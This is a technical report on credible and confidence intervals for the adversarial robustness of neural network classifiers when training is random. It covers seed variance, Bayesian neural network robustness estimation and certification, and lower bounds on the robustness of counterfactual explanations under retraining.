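# Credible intervals for robustness when training is random

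## What a robustness figure describes: one network or a training procedure

A neural network classifier is robust when small changes to its input leave its answer unchanged. This matters wherever inputs are noisy or someone has a motive to tamper with them. Researchers usually report robustness as the percentage of test inputs on which the network is robust. That percentage describes one trained network, and training is partly random. The software draws the starting weights at random, shuffles the training examples, and often randomly distorts images or switches off parts of the network. A number called the random seed determines these draws, so training with a different seed produces a different network even when everything else stays the same.

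Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, varying only the seed. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the networks' accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, they then counted how many of 100 test digits a computer could prove that no perturbation of a given small size would cause the network to classify differently. At a perturbation size of 0.007, the average was 54.3% and the standard deviation was 28.9 points, the same as for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best and worst seeds differed by as much as 83 points, so two people who ran the same code with different seeds could honestly report results that far apart.

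*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) treats variation between seeds under stress tests as a symptom of underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can produce many models that perform equally well on ordinary test data. But the effect is not always large. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, across five seeds each for ordinary and robustly trained MNIST networks, the number of directions along which an optimiser could find adversarial inputs varied only slightly. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured in each case.

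A figure such as "54% certified", given without further detail, could describe either a checkpoint or a training procedure. A checkpoint is one trained model with fixed weights. A training procedure specifies the architecture, data, loss function and optimiser, but not the random seed. Someone about to deploy a network needs the figure for the checkpoint, while someone who is comparing two training methods or will have to retrain later needs the figure for the procedure.

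One remedy is to treat the checkpoint as a random draw from the models that the training procedure could have produced, and state robustness as a range with a probability attached. This combination has no established name. Its parts come from research on verification, Bayesian statistics, and uncertainty in deep learning.

### Attack, proof and random sampling

Local robustness concerns a single input. Le and Cao define it for a network f and an input x:

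for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x).

Here f returns one score per class, argmax picks the class with the highest score, and ε is the radius of the perturbation ball, the set of altered inputs under consideration. The subscript p specifies the distance measure. Le and Cao use L∞, which allows every pixel to change at once, but none by more than ε. The definition doesn't require the predicted class to be correct, so a network that labeled every image a seven would be perfectly robust.

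An attack searches the ball around an input, often by following the gradient of the network's loss, for a counterexample that changes the predicted class. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not prove the network robust there, since a better search might have succeeded. The share of inputs on which an attack fails is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness.

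Certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a verifier completes a proof, is a lower bound on the network's robustness. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which Le and Cao used, computes limits on what the network can output anywhere in the ball, and splits the problem into smaller cases where those limits are too loose to decide. A completed proof rules out every attack within the ball, barring rounding errors. Le and Cao cite a benchmark built around floating-point error on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. If the verifier runs out of time (Le and Cao allowed five minutes per input), the input does not count as certified even though it may be robust.

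The third method drops the worst case. An evaluator draws perturbations at random and counts how many leave the answer alone. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the result at an input x as

PR(x, ε) = E[ 1{f(x′) = f(x)} ],

where x′ comes from a stated distribution over the ball and the indicator 1{·} equals one when the predictions match and zero otherwise. Zhao argues that this is the more practical quantity in benign surroundings, where it is enough to keep the risk low and nobody is hunting for the one bad point. That seems right, but the two kinds of figure can disagree completely. If one perturbation in a million flips the answer, probabilistic robustness at that input is 0.999999 and worst-case robustness is zero. Nor does random sampling by itself make a method probabilistic in this sense. Randomised smoothing averages a network's predictions over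 many noisy copies of the input, yet its purpose is to certify a safe radius, and Zhao accordingly classes it with the worst-case methods.

These measures all start from one input. Averaging over inputs gives one number per network. Let m be the network that training happened to produce and r(m) its true robustness, the probability that an input drawn from the population passes the chosen test. (With random perturbations, Zhao calls the average of PR over inputs total statistical robustness.) An evaluator can't observe r(m) directly, only r̂(m), the share of N test inputs that pass.

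### The model index and four targets

The symbol m labels one possible outcome of training and is a random variable until training finishes. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, write a network's prediction as a deterministic function of the data and the seed. The same approach works for robustness. With the data D held constant, we draw a seed s, and the pair (D, s) determines m. Parallel hardware can add further variation, which we may count as part of s. The distribution of m as the seed varies is the run distribution.

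Such labels have been used before. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes an "epistemic index", a random quantity that enters a network alongside the input and expresses uncertainty that more data could remove. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) writes out the simplest case, in which K separate networks are treated as a single network with an index drawn uniformly from 1 to K. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) points out a convenience of this approach, which is that one averages over the index and never over the weights. These papers use the index for predictions, so treating robustness as a function of it is a small extension.

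With m in place, four different quantities can lie behind one published percentage:

- r(m\*), the robustness of the checkpoint in hand, m\*;
- μ = E[r(m)], the average robustness over the run distribution;
- r(m_new), the robustness of a model that the procedure has yet to produce;
- r(m_ens), the robustness of an ensemble, several trained models whose predictions someone combines into one.

The average and the next run are easy to confuse, because μ is also the expected value of r(m_new). The difference matters when choosing between methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences for openly released models, RepNoise and BECON, by a harmfulness score after an attack, where lower is better. In one attack configuration, three seeds gave RepNoise 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20, and gave BECON 34.33, 33.05 and 32.90. RepNoise has the slightly better mean, 32.68 against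 33.43, but BECON is better on two of the three seeds. The main comparison had used only the first seed, on which RepNoise looked more than three times as good. Three seeds are too few to establish which defence is preferable, but they show that the answer may depend on whether one wants a good average or a good next run.

Training ten networks and keeping the most robust can be a legitimate way to get a good r(m\*), since verification applies to a specific network, but it doesn't support any claim about μ or r(m_new). Le and Cao reject the practice. They argue that picking a seed by its score amounts to tuning on the test data, and that a large gain from a lucky seed gives little confidence that the model has learned the structure of its problem. The first objection is sound, but selecting on one set of inputs and measuring on another addresses it. The second carries less weight for someone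 who will ship exactly one checkpoint, because a lucky seed doesn't make the selected network any less robust.

An ensemble is a separate case because its robustness can differ from that of every member and from the members' average robustness. Jain and Bates define a deep ensemble as the average of the predictions of networks that differ only in seed. In an invented example with two members and two classes, the members give class A probabilities of 0.90 and 0.45 at the original input, so the average is 0.675 and the ensemble answers A. At a perturbed input they give 0.55 and 0.10, so the average is 0.325 and the ensemble answers B. The ensemble's answer changes even though the first member favours A at both inputs and the second favours B at both. An ensemble can also be robust at an input where no member is, for example when three networks vote and each can be fooled, but no perturbation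 fools more than one of them.

### Prior, posterior and credible interval

Each of the four targets is an unknown number, which Bayesian statistics describes with a probability distribution. This distribution is called the prior before the data are observed and the posterior afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each candidate value.

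Suppose one checkpoint passes on k of N independent test inputs. If its true robustness is r, the likelihood is proportional to rᵏ(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. With a flat prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k + 1. It peaks at k/N and narrows as N grows. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior's probability.

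A confidence interval looks like a credible interval but means something different. If a method for making 95% confidence intervals is repeated many times with fresh data, 95% of the ranges it produces will contain the true value. That percentage describes the method, and any single published range either contains the true value or does not. A 95% credible interval does give a 95% probability that the true value lies in the published range, but this probability depends on a prior and a statistical model, either of which may be wrong. For one checkpoint and many test inputs, the two intervals are nearly the same. With three or ten training runs they may differ, because the prior then has real influence.

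Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a lecture note for graduate students, pairs confidence intervals with variation in the test set and credible intervals with variation between trained models. This is useful for teaching, but it combines two separate choices: which source of randomness to include and which kind of probability statement to make. The Beta interval above is a credible interval that includes only test-set variation, and a frequentist can put a confidence interval around the mean of several runs. In this report, "credible" refers only to the kind of probability statement.

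Two further terms recur in this literature. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no further study removes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and shrinks with more data or a better model. Researchers disagree about where seeds belong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, put random initial weights and data order on the epistemic side, under the name "procedural uncertainty", while granting that this part persists even with infinite training data. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, made 18,600 training runs to map the variation and read it as aleatoric. (They also use "robustness" for low variation between runs, a different notion from the one here.)

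The disagreement mostly disappears once it is clear which quantity is being estimated. The robustness of a network not yet trained, r(m_new), depends on a random seed, and no number of past runs removes that uncertainty. More runs do reduce uncertainty about μ, the mean robustness across training runs. For a network m\* that has already been trained, the seed is fixed, and testing on more inputs reduces the remaining uncertainty about r(m\*).

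### Two sources of variance in one score

Suppose somebody trains a model, draws a fresh test set and records the score r̂. How much would the score vary if they did the whole thing again? Start by splitting its distance from the average:

r̂ − μ = [r̂ − r(m)] + [r(m) − μ].

The first bracket is luck in the test inputs and the second is luck in training. Now square both sides and average over test sets and seeds. The cross term vanishes, because for any given m the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero (r̂ is an unbiased estimate of r(m)). What remains is the law of total variance:

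Var(r̂) = E[Var(r̂ | m)] + Var(r(m)).

For pass-or-fail tests on N independent inputs, Var(r̂ | m) equals r(m)(1 − r(m))/N, so the first term falls as the test set grows, but the second term, τ², does not. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same identity to scores for probabilistic forecasts in *A Tale of Two Variances* and call the first term evaluation noise. Each of their runs also draws a new training set, so their second term includes variation from the training data as well as the seed.

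In practice researchers rarely draw a fresh test set for every seed. They reuse one, and this hides part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the point for language models: rerunning an evaluation with new seeds on the same questions never exposes the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A slightly finer split shows where it goes. Let s(m, x) be 1 if model m passes on input x and 0 otherwise, and write

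s(m, x) = μ + a(m) + b(x) + c(m, x).

Here a(m) = r(m) − μ is the network's quality relative to the average run, b(x) is how much easier the input is than average for networks of this kind, and c(m, x) is the effect specific to that network on that input. On a shared test set, the average of b shifts every network's score by the same amount, so the spread across seeds reflects τ² + Var(c)/N but not Var(b)/N. Averaging over a hundred seeds would not reduce the missing term, and it can matter. In the five-seed experiment of *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, the length of adversarial perturbations varied less across seeds for one image than across images for one seed.

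Le and Cao divided their 100 test inputs into halves and correlated the ten networks' scores on one half with their scores on the other. The correlation never fell below 96.6% on MNIST, but it fell as low as 31.1% on photographs of the Martian surface, where the task is to spot frost. They conclude that a seed that does well on one set of inputs may not do well on another, and they doubt that more test data would help with the variance. By the calculation above, which is not theirs, the expected correlation is roughly τ²/(τ² + Var(c)/50), the fraction of the spread that comes from differences between the networks themselves. For MNIST that fraction is close to 1, so they are right that more images would change little. For the Mars networks at the worst radius it is about a third, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only ten networks. The rest of the spread is noise that shrinks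 as N grows, so more images should help there.

### Retraining as sampling

Cho's formulation supplies the link between repeated training and a credible interval. Learning is a random process, on this view, and every training run draws a set of weights from p(θ|D), the distribution of weights θ given the training data D, which Cho calls a posterior. (Whether ordinary retraining really samples a Bayesian posterior is a disputed matter.) The average loss l̄ on a test set D′ then has the distribution

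p(l̄ | D, D′) = ∫ p(l̄ | θ, D′) p(θ | D) dθ.

A 95% credible interval for test performance leaves 2.5% of this distribution below it and 2.5% above. Nobody can compute the integral for a realistic network, so Cho approximates it by training M models, testing each one, and using the M results as samples. The same method works for robustness if we record r̂ for each network instead of the loss. The interval then runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the M values. With ten runs, those percentiles are close to the lowest and highest values.

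Cho's interval is conditional on D′, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test set. It describes the spread of scores across individual runs, which makes it an interval for another run's score. Training more models makes the estimate of that spread more precise but does not shrink the interval towards a point. Using it as an interval for μ would therefore overstate the uncertainty about the average.

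An interval of this kind works well when the distribution has one peak, but Cho calls it "unnecessarily wide and uninformative" when there are several. If half of all runs end near 10% robustness and the other half near 90%, the 95% interval stretches from about 10% to about 90%, and most of it consists of values that no run produces. Cho suggests using a credible region instead, which is a set, possibly in several pieces, that holds the required probability and in which no point has lower density than any point outside. In the example, the region would be two short ranges, one around each peak. This is more useful to somebody planning a deployment, who can see from it that training either works or fails.

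### Three intervals

Let y stand for all the measured scores, and φ for the parameters of the run distribution, such as μ and τ. At the 95% level the definitions are:

- The checkpoint interval is a range [L, U] with P(L ≤ r(m\*) ≤ U | y) = 0.95. It concerns one fixed model.
- The mean interval is a range with P(L ≤ μ ≤ U | y) = 0.95. It concerns the average over the run distribution.
- The next-run interval is a range with P(L ≤ r(m_new) ≤ U | y) = 0.95. It is a predictive interval, and comes from p(r_new | y) = ∫ p(r_new | φ) p(φ | y) dφ.

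A checkpoint interval needs only test inputs, and with enough of them it can be made arbitrarily narrow. A mean interval needs several training runs, because even a million test inputs on one network don't show how other networks would perform. A next-run interval can't be made arbitrarily narrow, because the integral includes the spread of the run distribution even when φ is known exactly. An ensemble with fixed members is a single predictor, so a checkpoint interval applies to it, provided that the evaluator tests the combined predictor rather than averaging its members' scores.

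*Epistemic Modeling Uncertainty of Rapid Neural Network Ensembles for Adaptive Learning* (2023) makes a closely related distinction between the mean and the next run, but for a network's predictions rather than its robustness. It uses n networks with separate random initialisations to derive a posterior for the mean and variance of their predictions at a point, and then a predictive distribution for a further network, which is a t-distribution. In the standard version of this calculation, with an uninformative prior and a sample standard deviation s, the interval for the mean extends t·s/√n to either side of the sample average and the interval for the next run extends t·s·√(1 + 1/n), where t is the same multiplier in both. The next-run interval is therefore wider by a factor of √(n + 1), or about 3.3 for ten runs. The paper advises using more than three networks with an uninformative prior,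 and with three or fewer the predictive distribution has no finite variance.

Both formulas assume normally distributed values and no measurement error, but robustness is a share between 0 and 1, and an evaluator can only estimate it from a finite test set. With a spread like that of Le and Cao's MNIST networks, the normal interval for the next run would extend below 0 and above 1.

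## Bayesian neural networks: the chance that a sampled network is robust

One way to avoid the normal approximation is to fix an input and a set of allowed perturbations, then record whether each network is robust there instead of recording a percentage. The unknown quantity is then the probability that a randomly drawn network is robust. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) estimated this probability for Bayesian neural networks, which provide a distribution to draw networks from.

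A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training gives each weight a single value. This distribution, the weight posterior p(w|D), follows from a prior over the weights and the training data D. Each weight vector w drawn from the posterior defines an ordinary network fʷ, so w takes the place of the model index m.

Averaging the pass-or-fail score s(m, x) over inputs for one network gives r(m), while averaging it over networks for one input gives the probability that a sampled network is robust at that input. Knowing this probability for every input would still not tell us how r(m) varies between networks. Suppose it is 0.5 at every input. Half of the networks could be robust at every input and the rest at none, in which case r(m) is either 1 or 0. Or every network could be robust at half of the inputs, in which case r(m) is always 0.5. Computing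 an interval for the next network's r(m) therefore requires testing the same sampled networks on many inputs and keeping each network's results together.

### Two questions about one input

Let x\* be a test input and T a bounded set of inputs, typically a small ball around x\*. The softmax function σ turns a network's scores into class probabilities that add up to one. Problem 1 in Cardelli and colleagues is to find the probability that some input in T moves these class probabilities by more than a tolerance δ:

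p₁ = P( ∃ x ∈ T such that |σ(fʷ(x\*)) − σ(fʷ(x))| > δ | D ).

Problem 2 concerns the predicted class:

p₂ = P( ∃ x ∈ T such that class(x) ≠ class(x\*) | D ).

Both p₁ and p₂ are probabilities of failure. The Bayesian network counts as robust with probability at least 1 − η when p₁ ≤ η, and as safe with probability at least 1 − η when p₂ ≤ η.

In Problem 1, the only source of randomness is the weight posterior. Problem 2 also draws the class at random from the class probabilities instead of choosing the most probable one. This draw represents noise in the labels. When two classes are about equally probable, the drawn class can change even if the perturbation has hardly changed the outputs. A high p₂ may therefore mean that the image is ambiguous rather than that an attacker could exploit it.

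### Sample, verify, count

No formula gives p₁ or p₂ for a real network. But each draw of the weights produces a fixed network, and verifiers for fixed networks already exist. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior, or from an approximation to it. For Problem 2, also draw a class for x\*.
2. Run a verifier on the resulting fixed network and record whether the failure occurs anywhere in T.
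3. Divide the number of failures k by the number of networks n to get the current estimate, p̂ = k/n.
4. Compute a confidence interval for the true probability p from k and n, and use it to work out how many networks are enough.
5. Stop if n has reached that number. Otherwise return to step 1.

The user chooses an error tolerance θ and a probability γ in advance, and the stopping rule is meant to ensure that P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ γ. This is a confidence-interval guarantee, but the same k and n would also give a credible interval through the Beta posterior, with networks in place of test inputs.

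The simplest way to decide how many networks are enough is the Chernoff bound:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

For θ = γ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.689 and 2θ² is 0.005, so n must exceed 737.8 and the user needs 738 networks. Halving the tolerance θ to 0.025 roughly quadruples the number of networks to 2,952. Cutting γ tenfold while keeping θ at 0.05 raises it only to 1,199. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, although size affects how long each verification takes.

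The Chernoff bound holds whatever p is, so it has to allow for the worst case. A yes-or-no result has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at p = 0.05. Estimates therefore settle down sooner when nearly all networks give the same result. The Massart bound exploits this, but it depends on p, which is what we are trying to find. The algorithm gets round the problem by spending part of the allowed error, α, on the confidence interval in step 4, and then using the end of that interval nearest to one half. If b is that end and θ is small, the required number is roughly

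2b(1 − b) · ln(2/(γ − α)) / θ².

At b = 0.5, the Massart bound is the Chernoff formula with γ − α in place of γ, so it requires slightly more networks, but near 0 or 1 it requires far fewer. Cardelli and colleagues always use the smaller of the two numbers. With their settings of θ = γ = 0.075 and α = 0.05, the Chernoff bound requires 292 networks, while the Massart bound requires at most 171 once the whole interval lies below 0.1 and at most 181 once it lies above 0.9. If every network gives the same result, the loop ends after about 95 networks, assuming an exact binomial interval in step 4. This last calculation is not in the paper.

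The saving matters more when the tolerance is tight. Wicker's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), develops the same algorithm further and gives an example with a 1% error and 95% confidence. The Chernoff bound requires 18,445 networks in this case, and the sequential method can reduce this to 3,283.

### Three approximations to the posterior

Nobody can compute the weight posterior of a realistic network exactly, so Cardelli and colleagues compared three approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generates a chain of weight vectors whose long-run distribution is the true posterior. It requires no assumptions about the posterior's shape, but it is hard to apply to large networks. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, for the one closest to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a trained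 network and treats each resulting network as a sample from the posterior.

For Problem 1, the researchers trained a network with 512 hidden units to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and tested it on two MNIST images. Their verifier could not handle perturbations of a whole image, so they varied only the pixels of one chosen feature. They plotted the probability of robustness as the perturbation grew and the tolerance δ shrank. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, the probability changed smoothly, and it changed more with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. With dropout, it fell sharply from 1 to 0, as it would for a single fixed network. Because the three methods had similar accuracy, the researchers suspect that dropout understates the uncertainty about the weights. This explanation is plausible because earlier work had found the same without an adversary, but two images are limited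 evidence for it.

The Problem 2 experiments used all ten MNIST digits, and then two classes of German traffic sign with a convolutional network of about 4.3 million weights. Gradient-based attacks, each optimised for the particular network drawn, replaced the verifier. Across 50 MNIST images, the estimated probabilities bunched near 0 and 1 for dropout, and to a lesser extent for variational inference, but stayed closer to the average for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Dropout consistently withstood weak attacks, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did relatively better against strong ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also gave the highest robustness in every traffic-sign test, though it was sometimes less accurate than the other two methods. Estimating the probability for one image took 120 seconds on average.

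This does not establish that a better approximation to the posterior makes a network more robust, because a network that fits the data less closely may change its outputs less under attack for that reason alone. The MNIST network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached only about 87% accuracy, whereas Le and Cao stopped training their small classifiers at 99.4%.

If step 2 uses an attack, the loop only estimates how often that attack succeeds, because the guarantee on p̂ covers only the error from sampling networks. Wicker measured how much this can matter by running the loop with an attack and again with a proof method, interval bound propagation. The proof method starts with a range of values for each input, computes the range that each unit in the next layer could take, and continues to the output. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so some robust networks fail the check.

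A network counted as robust if a change of about 1% in the inputs could not move the output by more than 5%. On data from a simulated robot arm, the attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of the sampled networks, but the proof method certified an average probability of robustness of only 0.471. The true average could therefore lie anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.95 or more, and drawing more networks would not narrow that range. On data about yacht designs, the two figures were much closer, at 0.995 under attack and 0.883 by proof.

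### Regions of safe weights

Later methods certify whole regions of weights, which removes the sampling error. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues define H as the set of all weight vectors for which every input in T gives an output in an allowed set S. The probability that a sampled network is robust, P_safe, is the posterior probability of H. Nobody can compute H in full, but the probability of any part of it is a lower bound on P_safe.

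To find such parts, they sample a weight vector and build a box around it by letting every weight vary a little in both directions. They then pass the box of weights and the box of inputs through the network together. Each connection multiplies a weight range by an input range, and the smallest and largest products always occur at the ends of those ranges. If a weight lies between −1 and 2 and its input between 3 and 4, the endpoint products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8. When the final output range falls inside S, every network in the box is robust and the box counts as safe.

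Adding up the posterior probabilities of safe boxes that don't overlap gives a lower bound on the probability that a sampled network is robust. Variational methods usually treat the weights as independent Gaussians, which makes the probability of a box a product with one factor per weight. Similarly, one minus the total probability of non-overlapping boxes in which every network fails is an upper bound. Random draws only affect which boxes are tried, so both bounds hold with certainty for the posterior in use.

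Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a finite list of weight vectors, not a density, so each box shrinks to a single point. The lower bound is then the share of the listed networks that pass the check. This bound is certain for the list, but it doesn't measure how well the list represents the true posterior.

Boxes are hard to use because a network has many weights. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) works out the best case, a single box centred on the posterior mean. If the box extends three standard deviations either way, it contains about 99.7% of the probability for each weight. With 1,000 weights it contains less than 8% of the total, and covering the rest would take exponentially many boxes. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 units has 101,770 weights and biases. To contain half of the posterior probability,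 a single box would have to extend about 4.5 standard deviations either way for each one (again a calculation not in the paper), and the proof would have to cover every network inside the box.

Their remedy is to make each box as large as the proof allows. Pure iterative expansion enlarges a safe box step by step until the check fails. Gradient-guided iterative expansion also stretches the box further in directions where the gradient indicates that changing a weight does not bring the network closer to failure. With the same sampled weights and initial box size, pure iterative expansion never gives a worse bound than fixed-size boxes.

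The gains were large for some networks. With one hidden layer of 128 units and a perturbation radius of 0.025, fixed boxes certified an average probability of 26.0% over the test images, pure expansion 56.9% and gradient-guided expansion 58.4%. With two hidden layers of 1,024 units, none of the three methods certified anything, even at a radius of 0.001. For most architectures, the bounds were still lower than the estimates Batten and colleagues obtained from 50 sampled networks. They checked those networks by interval bound propagation, which misses some robust networks, so the true probability may be even further above the bounds.

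Batten and colleagues also found an error in the code released with a 2020 version of the box method, which had made its published bounds too high. The code added each weight's probabilities across boxes and then multiplied the sums, when it should have multiplied the weights' probabilities within each box and then added the results. Suppose there are two weights and two boxes, one containing the lower half of both weights' distributions and the other the upper half. Each box has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total is 0.5, but the faulty order gives (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. They corrected the code before making their comparison.

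The choice of training method can make certification easier. Wicker and colleagues trained with a "robust likelihood", which measures how well the weights fit the data under worst-case perturbations as well as on clean inputs. On MNIST architectures, they obtained useful bounds at a radius of 0.03 with this method, but had to reduce the radius to 0.001 with standard training.

Sampling usually seems the better choice for someone who only wants to know P_safe, because an estimate within 0.05 of the true value, with 95% confidence, is more informative than a guaranteed lower bound far below it. Sampling is also easier to extend to retrained networks, because it needs only a supply of networks. The box method needs a formula for the probability of a region of weights, which ordinary training with random seeds doesn't provide.

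### When the averaged prediction is robust

Bayesian networks normally make predictions by averaging over the posterior, so a user may never rely on a single sampled network. Wicker and colleagues accordingly distinguish two properties. Probabilistic robustness is P_safe, the probability that a sampled network is robust. (Zhao uses the same term for robustness to random perturbations. Here the network is random and the perturbation is the worst one.) Decision robustness concerns the class with the highest average probability,

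ŷ(x) = argmax over c of E[σ_c(fʷ(x))],

where the average is over the weight posterior. The decision is robust if ŷ(x) is the right class for every x in T. For a given input this is a plain yes or no.

Wicker illustrates the difference with five straight-line classifiers, whose posterior probabilities are 0.35, 0.21, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10. At one test point, three of them give the right class throughout the surrounding ball, and their probabilities add up to 0.66. Of the other two, one is wrong everywhere in the ball and the other is wrong in part of it. The averaged classifier is still right throughout the ball, so its decision is robust even though a sampled network has a 34% chance of not being robust there.

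Conversely, the averaged decision can be wrong even when almost all sampled networks are robust. Suppose that there are two classes and 99% of sampled networks are robust, but at some point in T they give the right class a probability of only 0.501. If the remaining 1% give it a probability of zero there, the average is 0.99 × 0.501, or about 0.496, and the decision is wrong. Even a very high probabilistic robustness therefore guarantees a robust decision only if the networks also have some margin. An attacker also has to find a single perturbation that changes the averaged decision, while probabilistic robustness allows a different perturbation for each network.

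The box method can also certify decisions. For each box, Wicker and colleagues compute the lowest probability that any network in the box could give the right class anywhere in T, and multiply this by the box's posterior probability. They count networks outside the boxes as giving the right class zero probability. If the total is above one half, no other class can be more probable than the right one. In detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, the method still gave useful bounds for images of 128 by 128 pixels, although the bounds fell considerably as the resolution rose.

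### Sampling error and posterior error

Suppose the sampling loop estimates a 70% probability of robustness, with θ = γ = 0.05. The tolerance of 0.05 is how far the estimate may be from the true probability, and drawing more networks reduces it. The 70% reflects uncertainty about whether any one network drawn from the posterior is robust. Even if we knew the probability was exactly 70%, about three in ten sampled networks would fail. Drawing more networks wouldn't change that proportion, but more training data could, by narrowing the posterior.

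All of this assumes that the draws come from the true posterior. In practice they usually come from an approximation q(w), so the loop estimates the probability of robustness under q, and the guarantee applies to that probability. The error relative to the true posterior can be as large as θ plus the difference between the probabilities of robustness under q and under the posterior. The loop does not bound this difference. In principle it can be as large as the total variation distance between q and the posterior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of weights. Both sample-size bounds also require independent draws, and draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are not fully independent because each one starts from the previous one.

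A poor approximation can also make the estimate look more precise than usual. For example, half of the posterior probability might lie in a region where every network is robust and half in a region where none is. If variational inference has found only the first region, every sampled network passes. With the settings of Cardelli and colleagues, the loop then stops after about 95 draws and reports a probability of 1, although the true value is 0.5. The Massart bound requires the fewest networks when the result is near 0 or 1, and an approximation that is too narrow tends to produce such results.

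Narrow posterior approximations are common enough to affect published benchmarks. Batten and colleagues note that the six MNIST networks they took from earlier work had posterior standard deviations of about 0.00001 per weight. For the network with a single hidden layer of 256 units, the certified probability was above 99.9% or below 0.1% on 89.1% of the correctly classified images. They added two networks with standard deviations about a hundred times larger, which were about as accurate on clean images and more robust to attack.

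## Retrained models: a credible lower bound from yes-or-no checks

Each retrained network is a draw from the run distribution itself, so retraining requires no approximation to a weight posterior. An evaluator can therefore run the same yes-or-no check on several retrained models and compute a credible interval from the number that pass. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) does this with a method called BetaRCE, for a problem that involves no attacker.

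A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. A bank might tell a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debts had been a third lower. Reducing the debts that much may take the applicant a year, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. The new model could then refuse the applicant even though they followed the explanation.

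"Robustness" here means that the answer for one fixed input stays the same when the model changes. In adversarial robustness, the model stays fixed and the input changes. An explanation can hold for every retrained model even if a tiny perturbation of the input would fool them all. The same statistics apply to both kinds of robustness because they use only a yes-or-no result from each model. That result could also be whether a verifier can certify a particular digit, or whether at least half of a test set is certified, though the latter discards how far above or below half each network scored.

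### Admissible models and two kinds of guarantee

Let M be the current model and x_cf the input that the explanation recommends. The explanation is robust to a change from M to M′ if M(x_cf) = M′(x_cf). No explanation is robust to every conceivable change, so Stępka and colleagues ask the user to say in advance which changes to expect, which can include new seeds, other architectures or altered training data. Their "space of admissible models" is the probability distribution of models that result from completely retraining M with settings drawn from those changes. If only the seed changes, this distribution is the run distribution.

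Write q for the probability that a model drawn from it keeps the recommended class:

q = P(M′(x_cf) = M(x_cf)).

An explanation is δ-robust if q ≥ δ. Since q is unknown, a second definition allows for estimation error. Given the results y from the retrained models tested so far, the explanation is (δ, α)-robust if

P(q > δ | y) > α.

With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.95, the definition requires a posterior probability above 95% that more than 90% of admissible models would approve the applicant. (δ and α had other meanings in the discussion of Bayesian networks.) As with sampled Bayesian networks, testing more models reduces the uncertainty about q but not the variation between models.

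### From a count to a lower bound

Suppose that the bank retrains k models and z of them keep the class. If the runs are independent, the likelihood is proportional to qᶻ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ᶻ. BetaRCE starts from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), whose density is proportional to q^(−1/2)(1 − q)^(−1/2). Multiplying the two gives

p(q | y) ∝ q^(z − 1/2) (1 − q)^(k − z − 1/2),

which is a Beta distribution with parameters z + 0.5 and k − z + 0.5. In practice, the algorithm sets a = b = 0.5, adds one to a for each model that keeps the class and one to b for each model that changes it. It then finds the lower bound L, the point with posterior probability 1 − α below it, and accepts the explanation if L ≥ δ. If 19 of 20 models keep the class, the posterior is Beta(19.5, 1.5) and L is about 0.82 at α = 0.95. The explanation passes for δ = 0.8 and fails for δ = 0.9.

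The Jeffreys prior is a standard default because it leads to the same conclusions whether one works with probabilities or another scale, such as odds. But it is not neutral in every sense, because its density is U-shaped. It gives values of q above 0.9 a probability of about 20%, compared with 10% under the uniform prior Beta(1, 1).

The Clopper-Pearson bound, a frequentist alternative, needs no prior. It is the value of q at which a result at least as good as the one observed would have a 5% probability. With no failures, qᵏ = 0.05, so L = 0.05^(1/k). The uniform prior gives almost the same formula, L = 0.05^(1/(k + 1)). The following 95% lower bounds come from these formulas and are not in the paper.

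| Method | 10 models, no failures | 20 models, no failures | 50 models, no failures | 10 models, one failure | 20 models, one failure | 50 models, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
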